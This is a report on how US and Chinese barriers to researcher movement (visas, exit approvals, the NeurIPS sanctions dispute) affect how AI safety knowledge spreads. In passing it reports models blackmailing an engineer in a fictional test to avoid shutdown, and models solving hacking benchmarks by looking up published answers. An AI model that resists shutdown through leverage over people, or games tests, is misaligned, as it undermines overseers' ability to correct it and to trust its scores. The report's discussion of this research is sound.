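# How barriers to researcher movement between the US-led bloc and China affect the spread of AI safety knowledge

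## What safety knowledge is and how it crosses borders

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a system is dangerous. "Safety knowledge" means the methods, results and practical know-how of this research. American and Chinese institutions both produce it, and for decades researchers, most of them Chinese, crossed the Pacific to study, take jobs and work together. Governments on both sides have since raised mobility barriers, meaning laws, rules, costs or threats that make it harder for researchers to cross a border to study, work or meet. This report examines whether safety knowledge still spreads between the two sides if researchers can no longer move.

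A bloc is a group of countries aligned in a rivalry, here mainly the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. Most of the evidence concerns the US-China pair. The two countries lead in AI, and their researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). On safety topics, China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors. But in the same data, a large majority of American safety research has no foreign co-author, which limits how much joint authorship can matter.

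Countries in the US-led bloc also differ from one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a shared research agenda with contributions from more than 100 people from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research academy, all in a personal capacity. None came from a US government agency; the Americans worked for universities, companies and non-profits. Allies also make their own arrangements. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a British-German statement on working together on AI safety. A barrier between the US and China therefore does not necessarily apply between the UK and China, and a study of US-China papers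 can miss knowledge that travels through a third country.

### Alignment research and evaluation research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of one Claude model. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate of misaligned actions across three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

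Evaluation research measures what AI systems can do, including dangerous abilities, and how they behave. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models repeatedly on the same hacking exercises with increasingly large computing budgets. It measured each model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, a budget twenty times larger raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The models themselves hadn't changed, so a reader who sees the score without the budget can badly misjudge the danger.

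### What people write down and what they don't

Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in papers, code, datasets or model files. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by working with someone who has it. A single test of a dangerous ability involves both. Cybench, for instance, consists of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, and a model solves each one by finding a secret string of characters. The puzzles and many models' scores are public, so a laboratory in Beijing can download them as easily as one in California.

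Running such a test well takes more than downloading it. Testers want to know the best that a model can do, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. They write better instructions, give the model software tools, let it make several attempts, or build a program that guides it step by step. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that this work, called elicitation, can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. It describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute has turned part of the craft into a checklist. For the more intuitive parts, which could fairly be called tacit knowledge, it relies on evolving norms within what it calls a community of practice.

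Testers also have to notice when a result is invalid. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the step-by-step records of its past tests and found that two OpenAI models had solved some Cybench puzzles by looking up published solutions online. It found three such cases for one model and one for the other, and each counted as a success even though it showed only that the model could search the web.

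Scores can also understate what a model can do. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among 6,390 test records. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents many more cases, including a scoring bug that understated one model's ability by 16%. It also re-examines the records of a test in which models act as airline customer-service agents. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the test to understate the performance of leading models by nearly 50%, on a measure that requires success in all five attempts. All of this evidence comes from AI evaluation itself. It shows that the know-how affects the result, but not that people can acquire it only in person.

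### From a barrier to a weaker norm

The worry about barriers assumes a chain of effects. Barriers reduce how often researchers move and meet, so they write fewer cross-bloc papers, meaning papers with at least one author at an institution in each bloc. Each side then adopts the other's safety methods more slowly, or adopts fewer of them. Eventually, the two sides share weaker safety norms. A safety norm is a shared expectation about what responsible AI developers and researchers do, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release.

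Visa rules, researcher movement, joint papers and the reading of published work do not always change together. A visa rule may keep few people apart if they can meet in Singapore or by video. It may also have a chilling effect, in which far more people than the rule covers give up lawful travel or collaboration because they fear suspicion or punishment. Joint papers may continue even when fewer researchers move, since colleagues who already know each other can keep writing together from a distance. A returnee, a researcher who trained or worked abroad and then went home, may even bring in new foreign partners. If joint papers disappear, each side can still read everything the other publishes.

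The last link is perhaps the weakest. Two companies can know the same testing methods and still differ on whether to delay a profitable release. Norms can also spread without joint research, for example through unofficial ("track 2") dialogues, where experts from rival countries meet without formally representing their governments. A fall in cross-bloc papers alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has lost safety knowledge, and even weaker evidence about norms.

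### What the records capture and miss

Migration records, such as visa counts or changes in the affiliations listed on a researcher's papers, show who moved and roughly when. They omit students who never applied, so they cannot distinguish those deterred by barriers from those who lost interest. Affiliations also miss short visits and engineers whose employers publish nothing. Neither source shows what people knew when they arrived.

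Joint papers are better evidence of collaboration, but they miss much of it. For *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, Laudel (2002) interviewed scientists and found that about half of their collaborations left no trace in formal publications, and about a third earned only a line in the acknowledgements. Her study long predates modern AI, so the proportions may differ in that field. Counts of joint papers can also overstate collaboration, because one person with posts in both blocs can produce a "cross-bloc" paper alone.

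Raw counts of joint papers also rise when countries publish more, so researchers compare them with expected collaboration, the number of joint papers two countries would have if partners were matched by chance, given how much each country collaborates overall. Suppose the world's researchers form 10,000 pairs, and Americans fill 6,000 of the 20,000 places and Chinese researchers 4,000. By chance, a fifth of the Americans would have a Chinese partner, which gives 1,200 pairs. If the true number is 600, the two countries work together half as much as expected. Fragmentation means both that two communities work together and cite each other less than their sizes predict, and that the gap is widening.

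Counting safety research also requires deciding which papers qualify. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a source of many such counts, uses a deliberately broad definition that includes bias and explainability as well as alignment. It identifies papers with an automated classifier and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. It covers only papers in English, so its counts omit work that Chinese teams publish only in Chinese.

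Citations show that an author read a paper, or at least wanted to acknowledge it. They miss companies that adopt a published method without acknowledging it. Authors also tend to cite people from their own country. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) compared the number of citations between countries with the number that the countries' sizes would predict. China had the strongest home bias of any major country in nearly all the fields studied. With this bias corrected, China ranked fourth in the world for citations, behind the US, the UK and Germany. The finding is about science in general, but it suggests that a rising count of citations to Chinese safety papers is not proof that foreigners are using them.

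None of these records shows by itself what a barrier caused. For that, many studies use difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Take a new visa rule and two groups of American laboratories, with invented numbers:

| Papers per laboratory per year | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
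| Laboratories with Chinese partners | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Laboratories with partners elsewhere | 8 | 10 | +2 |

Over the same period, average output fell by one paper a year at the laboratories in the first row and rose by two at those in the second. Had the first group's output grown by two as well, it would have reached 12. The estimated effect of the rule is therefore −1 − 2 = −3 papers a year, rather than the −1 that the first row alone would give. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains that, in the simplest case, this method requires only four averages and some subtraction.

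This comparison assumes that the two groups would have grown equally without the rule, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. They usually check whether the groups moved together before the rule, which requires several years of earlier data. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews this practice and methods for cases where the trends differ somewhat. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) points out that even if the groups moved together before the rule, this does not prove they would have stayed parallel afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

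This is a practical difficulty for US-China research. China kept its borders largely closed for almost three years from 2020, so laboratories with Chinese partners would have lost visits under any visa policy. A chilling effect may also deter some Chinese applicants from the comparison laboratories in the second row, in which case the subtraction would understate the damage.

### How much movement should matter

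There is a good case that open publication makes movement nearly irrelevant. Alignment research needs no rare equipment that people must travel to see in use, and much of it ends up as text, code and data. Kutasov and colleagues published the steps they used to make their best training data and what happened when they left a step out. Misaligned actions were about nineteen times as common without the last step, in which a model rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. A developer anywhere can learn from this which step needs care, without meeting anyone from Anthropic. For general findings, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is a free synthesis by more than 100 experts.

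Tacit knowledge can also be written down. After its search for spoiled results, CAISI published advice on how to conduct one. It recommended starting with AI reviewers that raise too many alarms, weeding out the false ones by hand, and telling the reviewers what the intended solution was. Rivals also have reasons to share such knowledge. The Singapore Consensus compares AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete on aircraft but collaborate on safety information because an accident anywhere harms everyone. During the Cold War, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

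The opposing case is that the most useful safety knowledge travels with people, and it can grant most of this. American officials could share those devices, Bucknall and colleagues note, partly because the early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Elicitation is neither simple nor harmless in that way. A technique that brings out a model's dangerous best can also make the model a better product, and Bucknall and colleagues consider it particularly sensitive to share with a rival for that reason. If companies and governments keep such techniques out of print, the remaining route is a person who has used them. (The same fact is an argument for barriers, if one's aim is to deny a rival those techniques.)

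Researchers also have to notice and trust published work before they use it. The best numbers on this come from chemistry. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) found that Chinese articles receive half as many American citations as articles from other countries. Much of that gap reflects differences between the papers, but after careful controls for quality, they still found 28% fewer citations. Only Chinese authors with unusually deep networks in the US could make up part of the shortfall. AI researchers share papers and code online faster than chemists do, so the gap may well be smaller in AI safety, though it is unlikely to be zero.

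Much then depends on what testers choose to post. CAISI discovered that it had been running a popular programming test with internet access while others ran it without, which can change the scores. The test's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setting, but CAISI's staff worked it out without anyone having to travel, using test records that other evaluators had put online. If those records had been private, someone would have had to know whom to ask.

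## The barriers to movement on each side

Neither government designed its main barriers with AI safety in mind. The American ones apply to Chinese students with military ties, to foreign workers of any nationality and to organisations under sanctions. The Chinese ones apply mostly to people with valuable technical knowledge. These barriers affect alignment researchers largely incidentally, because of their first degree, their employer or their general skill in AI. A barrier may stop a researcher from taking a doctorate in California but not from attending a conference there, or from travelling to the US but not from publishing there.

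### American visas and investigations

The clearest American barrier is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020. It stops Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they have ties to an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. Past ties count, so a first degree from such a university is enough to bar an applicant. The State Department has never published its list of institutions. Applicants generally assume the list includes seven universities close to the defence industry, among them Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, both of which train many AI researchers.

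By September 2020 the department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. President Biden left it in place, and it lasts until a president terminates it.

The proclamation covers only student and exchange-visitor visas, and it exempts undergraduates. A Beihang professor can still apply for an ordinary visitor visa to give a talk. Officials may also exempt fields of study that they think would not contribute to military-civil fusion. AI safety has no exemption, and a visa officer would be reluctant to accept that research on how well models hack has no military use.

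The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage. The initiative did not restrict travel, but many of its cases against academics were about whether they had disclosed Chinese posts and grants. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021. The department ended the programme in February 2022, conceding that the programme had created a perception of bias. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to set up a successor, but the Senate never passed the bill.

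Investigations of Chinese scientists at American universities have continued since the China Initiative ended. In March 2026, a Reuters report carried by The Standard described a growing number of inquiries into their alleged ties to mainland institutions. Fear among researchers has also persisted. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a large public university said that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find. Both men were giving personal impressions from AI and computer science, and neither was speaking about safety research in particular.

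The student-visa changes of 2025 were broader and much less consistent. In late May American consulates stopped scheduling new student interviews, then resumed in June after the State Department told officers to check applicants' social media. Also in May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Within two weeks Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. That month the Department of Homeland Security proposed replacing students' open-ended permission to stay with a fixed term of up to four years, which is shorter than many doctorates. Chinese students choosing a doctoral programme that year could not know which of these positions would still hold when they graduated.

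In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled foreign staff, whatever the worker's nationality. Immigration officials later said the payment doesn't apply to people who change status inside the country. An American laboratory could therefore hire a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Berkeley without paying it, but would have to pay for a researcher living in Beijing. The order allows exceptions in the national interest, which an AI safety researcher might conceivably get, though it doesn't mention safety. The payment was due to expire after twelve months, on 21 September 2026, unless the president renewed it. A separate rule, in effect since February 2026, gives better-paid applicants better odds in the annual H-1B lottery, which favours senior engineers at AI companies over people starting out.

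### Chinese controls on leaving

Most Chinese citizens can travel abroad freely. The exceptions used to be senior officials, executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields such as nuclear research. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, has reported that the exceptions now include AI staff at private companies. According to its 26 May report, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (ThePrint, 2026), certain founders, researchers and executives need official approval before any foreign trip. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, rather than simply by rank or employer. The companies affected include Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading model developers. A later Bloomberg report, summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), dates the curbs to the beginning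 of 2026.

The requirement looks like the latest step in a gradual tightening. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans but didn't need permission to travel. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, without forbidding them to go. Later, Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators investigated the sale and eventually ordered the companies to undo it. According to the Financial Times, they also barred two of the founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources did not tie the wider travel curbs to that case.

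On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now covered some families. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for short trips, according to the summary of the report in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The rule is not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg could not establish whether it covers every restricted person's family. Two of Bloomberg's sources said government agencies had already told several specialists about the rule.

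All of this comes from one news organisation, Bloomberg, and the industry ministry did not answer its questions in May. The reports are consistent with each other and fairly specific, so some such system probably exists. But Bloomberg does not report how many people the system covers or how often officials refuse approval. If they nearly always grant it, the system would be more of a nuisance than a barrier. Bloomberg also does not mention an exemption for safety meetings. The people most likely to need approval are those who build China's strongest models, whom a foreign evaluator would also most want to meet.

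The published law is narrower. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new exit and entry rules on 31 July 2026, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export control or on the import and export of technology, and the violation could endanger China's industrial or technological security (Xinhua, *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定*, 2026). Citizens can also be banned from leaving for six months to three years on other grounds, such as committing offences abroad that harm national security, but the technology clause doesn't specify how long a ban lasts.

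Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal. They may withhold both if the case involves national security or a criminal investigation, and this exception could easily cover a case about AI.

The clause is narrower than news reports have tended to suggest. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that it applies only after a violation. They add that nobody can lose the right to leave China merely because of their job or employer, and that the rules create no general system of exit permits. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the clause more broadly, as a ban on citizens whom the state considers a potential threat to technology security.

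If they are right, the new rules cannot be the legal basis for the approvals that Bloomberg describes, since officials reportedly require them even of people who have broken no rule. The approvals must then rest on something unpublished, perhaps instructions passed through employers. Song and Guan distinguish an organisation's internal travel approvals from a formal ban that border officers enforce, but the distinction may matter little to an engineer at DeepSeek who needs the company's goodwill.

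It is unclear how officials will use the technology clause. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that terms such as security "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders must wait for actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official, argued that the rules give legal cover to border practices that previously had none.

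The clause may affect how careful people behave before officials apply it. Song and Guan advise companies to check, before a trip, what information an employee will share and whether any of it falls under export controls. They ask whether a conversation, a laptop or remote access to a server could count as a transfer of technology, and they name AI researchers among the staff who need particular attention. Presenting a published paper would raise few concerns in such a review, but a researcher might well decide not to explain over dinner how a team gets the most out of a model in a dangerous-capability test, which is the kind of conversation that passes on tacit knowledge.

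Investment regulations in force since 1 July 2026 also restrict companies from "dispatching technical personnel across borders", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. This would affect a Chinese company that wanted to staff a laboratory abroad, but not an academic making a short visit.

### The NeurIPS dispute

Researchers who cannot travel can usually still submit papers. For a few days in March 2026, however, it was unclear whether many Chinese researchers could submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. A California foundation runs NeurIPS, so American sanctions law applies wherever the conference is held.

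In its handbook for the 2026 conference, published on 23 March, the foundation said that American law forbade it to provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing institutions under sanctions, and that it could not accept their papers. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The handbook linked to a general search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions.

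That link caused most of the trouble, because the tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, explains the difference. The strictest list names "Specially Designated Nationals", or SDNs, with whom Americans may have almost no dealings. Another list names companies that the US government connects with China's military, including the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It only bars Americans from trading those companies' securities and doesn't restrict reviewing their papers. By linking to the general tool, NeurIPS appeared to ban both groups.

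The China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. A day later the much larger China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST also stopped taking applications for money to attend, and offered instead to fund domestic conferences or foreign ones that respect Chinese academics. It said its funding programmes would no longer count NeurIPS papers as research output. According to The Standard, CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese academic society had assessed it.

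Some of the protest came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to any listed institution, announced that she would not review for the conference, as The Transmitter reports in *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

NeurIPS narrowed the rule on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. In an apology on the NeurIPS (2026) website, the organisers blame a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and deny that they meant to exclude more people than the law requires. The corrected rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars SDNs and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It expressly admits institutions on the other lists, so Huawei can submit again. A second NeurIPS site still carried this wording in September. The rule has no exemption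 for safety research, so barred institutions cannot submit papers on safety evaluations either.

The remaining ban covers Chinese entities on the SDN list, which Tang puts at about 873, though few of them are likely to write machine-learning papers. Its legal basis is unsettled because no court has ruled on whether peer review is a "service" under these sanctions, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. Some precedents support a permissive reading. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, and in a 2024 settlement it accepted that, under narrow conditions, letting a sanctioned person speak at a public conference is not a service. But NeurIPS narrowed its rule based on its own reading of the law, and a stricter reading or a longer list could exclude more people.

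CAST did not reverse its own measures. In April, The Wire China reported that CAST still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists. With the May deadline approaching, one Chinese researcher could not decide whether to submit. Another, who had previously helped run the reviewing, said many colleagues would stay away for fear that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. By then the American rule no longer kept them out, but the reaction they expected in China deterred them. CAST and other national bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

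It is not yet clear how many stayed away, because the conference does not open in Sydney until 6 December 2026, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. For comparison, the main programme received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Proposals for workshops, the smaller sessions where much safety research is first presented, rose significantly in 2026 to 477, NeurIPS (2026) announced in August. That rules out a general collapse of interest, but the announcement gives no breakdown by country, so growth elsewhere could mask a fall in Chinese proposals.

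The break seems incomplete. The organising committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University, and a chair of the evaluations and datasets track works at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) celebrates Liu Tie-Yan as the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute. But these are prominent people, and a doctoral student who needs CAST's money or approval is in a weaker position.

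Another conference that year suggests that academic penalties may matter less than visas. The China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of IJCAI, a large AI conference that met in Bremen in August. Chinese authors still submitted more papers than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, but visa problems kept many of them from attending. A lower rating is milder than a call for a boycott, so NeurIPS may turn out differently. The Bremen case also shows that European visa problems can keep Chinese researchers away even when no American rule is involved.

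### Visa-free travel to China

China, by contrast, has made it easier for foreigners to visit. In December 2023 it began admitting citizens of five European countries and Malaysia without a visa for up to 15 days. It has since expanded the scheme to more than 40 countries, including Australia, Japan and South Korea, and raised the limit to 30 days. Visitors may come for business, tourism, family visits, exchanges or transit, but not to take a job or study for a degree. In November 2025 the government extended the scheme to the end of 2026.

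China's visa waiver does not cover Americans. Since December 2024, however, they have been able to spend up to ten days in much of China without a visa if they are on their way to a third country or region. An American could stop in Shanghai for a workshop on the way to Singapore, but would need a visa to fly from the US to Shanghai and straight back.

A German evaluator can therefore visit a Beijing laboratory with little paperwork, while the laboratory's best engineer may need permission to travel to Germany. Travel in one direction is enough for some purposes, since the two can work together in either city. More foreigners are arriving in China. They made 21.3 million border crossings in the first quarter of 2026, 22.3% more than a year earlier, according to official figures in GMT8 Press' *National Immigration Administration* (2026). But that total counts entries and exits separately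 and is not limited to researchers.

A visa waiver does not remove the fear of arrest either. In June 2026 Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, on accusations of endangering national security. The US government calls the detention wrongful, while the Chinese government maintains that he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. He does not work on AI, but a university lawyer would probably mention his case when advising an AI safety researcher on a trip to China.

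Under the new exit and entry rules, whoever writes an invitation letter for a visa applicant is responsible for its accuracy, and an organisation that supplies a false one faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $7,000). A visitor who lies on a visa application can be barred from entering for one to five years. The rules pose little risk to honest hosts, though some may want to settle the programme before inviting anyone.

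### Which contacts each barrier blocks

| Contact | Barrier | Who comes under it | Basis and status | Exemption for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate study or research stay in the US | Proclamation 10043 | Chinese citizens with present or past ties to military-linked institutions | Published; since June 2020, no end date | None by name; officials may exempt fields they consider harmless |
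| Any study in the US | Social-media checks; threatened visa revocations | All foreign students for the checks; Chinese students for the threat | Checks since June 2025; Trump soon contradicted the threat | None |
| Job in the US | $100,000 H-1B payment | Employers hiring from abroad, any nationality | Published; September 2025, for twelve months unless renewed | None by name; national-interest exceptions |
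| Joint work with Chinese institutions | China Initiative | Mainly US-based researchers with Chinese ties | Ended February 2022; other investigations continue | None |
| Any trip out of China, including conferences | Travel approvals | Selected AI founders, researchers and executives; some spouses and children | Unnamed sources; since early 2026, families reported in September | None reported |
| Any trip out of China | Exit ban under the State Council rules | Citizens who broke technology-export rules and may endanger security | Published; since 15 September 2026 | None in the technology clause |
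| Posting abroad by a Chinese company | Outbound investment rules | Companies sending technical staff | Published; since 1 July 2026 | None reported |
| Paper or review at NeurIPS | Sanctions rule | SDNs and their affiliates | Published; narrowed on 27 March 2026 | None |
| Funding and career credit for NeurIPS | CAST's measures | Chinese researchers who rely on CAST | Announced March 2026; credit still refused in April | None reported |
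| Short visit to China | Ordinary visa requirement | Americans, except on transit stays of up to ten days | Published; citizens of more than 40 other countries may stay 30 days | None |

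## How researchers' movements have changed

China now keeps a larger share of the AI researchers it educates, and more of those who study abroad return. Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. New students, researchers who stay and researchers who return are separate groups, and a barrier can affect one without affecting the others. For instance, a student-visa rule matters little to a professor with permanent residence.

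### How to count people who move

Online CVs cover people from the start of their careers, before they have published anything. Two sources are ORCID, a free registry where academics post their education and jobs, and OpenReview, the platform that handles submissions to NeurIPS. But people have to fill in their own histories, and those who do are not typical of all researchers. ORCID users, for example, publish more than others. The think tank Carnegie China could reconstruct full careers for only about 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. If students in Beijing are more likely to complete their profiles than engineers at Google, its count will overrepresent China.

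Tracking moves by comparing the affiliations on a researcher's successive papers requires nothing from the researcher, but a move shows up only when the next paper appears. Software also has to work out which of the many people named Wei Zhang wrote each paper. If it treats two of them as one person, it can record a move that never happened.

Samples of conference authors are easy to repeat every few years, but they measure who publishes at the conference, which is not quite the same as who is good at AI. In March 2026 The Economist pointed out that Chinese academics often need top conference papers for promotion, while much of America's best talent works in laboratories that publish little. Both facts raise China's share of the sample. These samples also tend to use the country of a first degree as a stand-in for nationality, so a student from Shanghai whose first degree is from Berkeley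 counts as American.

Job-site profiles include engineers who never publish, but they can be out of date, and Western sites cover China poorly. Broader commercial databases may also lack data on China. For example, the company Zeki tracks about 800,000 people working in AI across 115 countries, not including China, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using Zeki's data, states in its highlights that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. This is probably the most alarming figure on the subject, but the report's detailed section instead measures net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. On a twelve-month rolling average, the US net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 people in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Net flow can fall because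 more people leave, even if just as many arrive. The drop does suggest that the US has become less attractive to AI workers in general, but the data exclude China, so they are poor evidence about movement between the US and China.

### Where leading researchers train and work

The standard source on researcher movement between the US and China is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, first published in 2020. It recorded where a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 had studied and where they worked. The institute repeated the study for 2022. The Economist later applied the tracker's method to 600 random papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China did a similar study of the same conference using the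 OpenReview histories.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China (tracker, The Economist) | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| First degree from China (Carnegie China) | – | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China (tracker, The Economist) | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in China (Carnegie China) | – | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the US (tracker, The Economist) | 59% | 42% | 32% |
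| Working in the US (Carnegie China) | – | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree who remained in China (The Economist) | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree who had gone back (The Economist) | 12% | – | 28% |

The two 2025 counts differ by a few points, as expected with different samples, but in both, China has overtaken the US since 2022.

The number of Chinese-educated authors working abroad has very probably risen since 2019, although their share of all authors at the conference has fallen. In 2019, two-thirds of the authors educated in China worked elsewhere, making up about 19% of all authors. By 2025, it was a third of a much larger group, or 16% of all authors. The conference grew by far more than enough to offset that decline, with submissions rising 38% in 2025 alone, according to KrASIA. The biggest change is that China now produces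 far more researchers and employs most of the additional ones itself.

American institutions have also become more dependent on people from China. In 2019, 27% of the tracker's authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. The Economist puts the 2025 figure at roughly 35%, the same as the share who had earned theirs in the United States.

There is little evidence on how many Chinese students have recently come to the United States to study AI. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) see signs that a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never come to America, but they call the data limited. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the country's AI-relevant doctorates, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), yet nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese students entering these programs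 after the visa changes of 2025. A conference sample would include few of them yet, because a student who arrived in autumn 2025 may not publish at NeurIPS for another year or two.

In the tracker's 2019 sample, 100 people had a Chinese first degree and worked at an American institution. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates have stayed long term, so the 87% who stayed is close to normal despite the investigations and the pandemic. However, these 100 people were already publishing at a top conference by 2019, so their choices are a weak guide to what someone who graduates in 2027 will do.

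The Economist found that the share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12% to 28%. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 researchers stayed, because the two studies covered different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same individuals over time, whereas The Economist looked at people who published in 2025, including recent graduates and people who had studied in countries other than the US. The share who return may also rise as recent graduates get older. The *China AI Atlas*, an anonymous website that infers careers from OpenReview profiles, notes that recent cohorts are very large and that many members have yet to decide whether to return.

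DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, relies on both home-grown researchers and returnees. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) traces the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved internationally, 70.3% ended up in China. The 70.3% figure can't be read as the return rate of Chinese researchers in general, since people who write papers for DeepSeek are more likely than most to live in China.

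Very few researchers move from the United States to China. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers foreigners large research grants, but for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Contact through long-term moves therefore depends almost entirely on whether Chinese researchers are willing and free to travel.

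### The break in 2016

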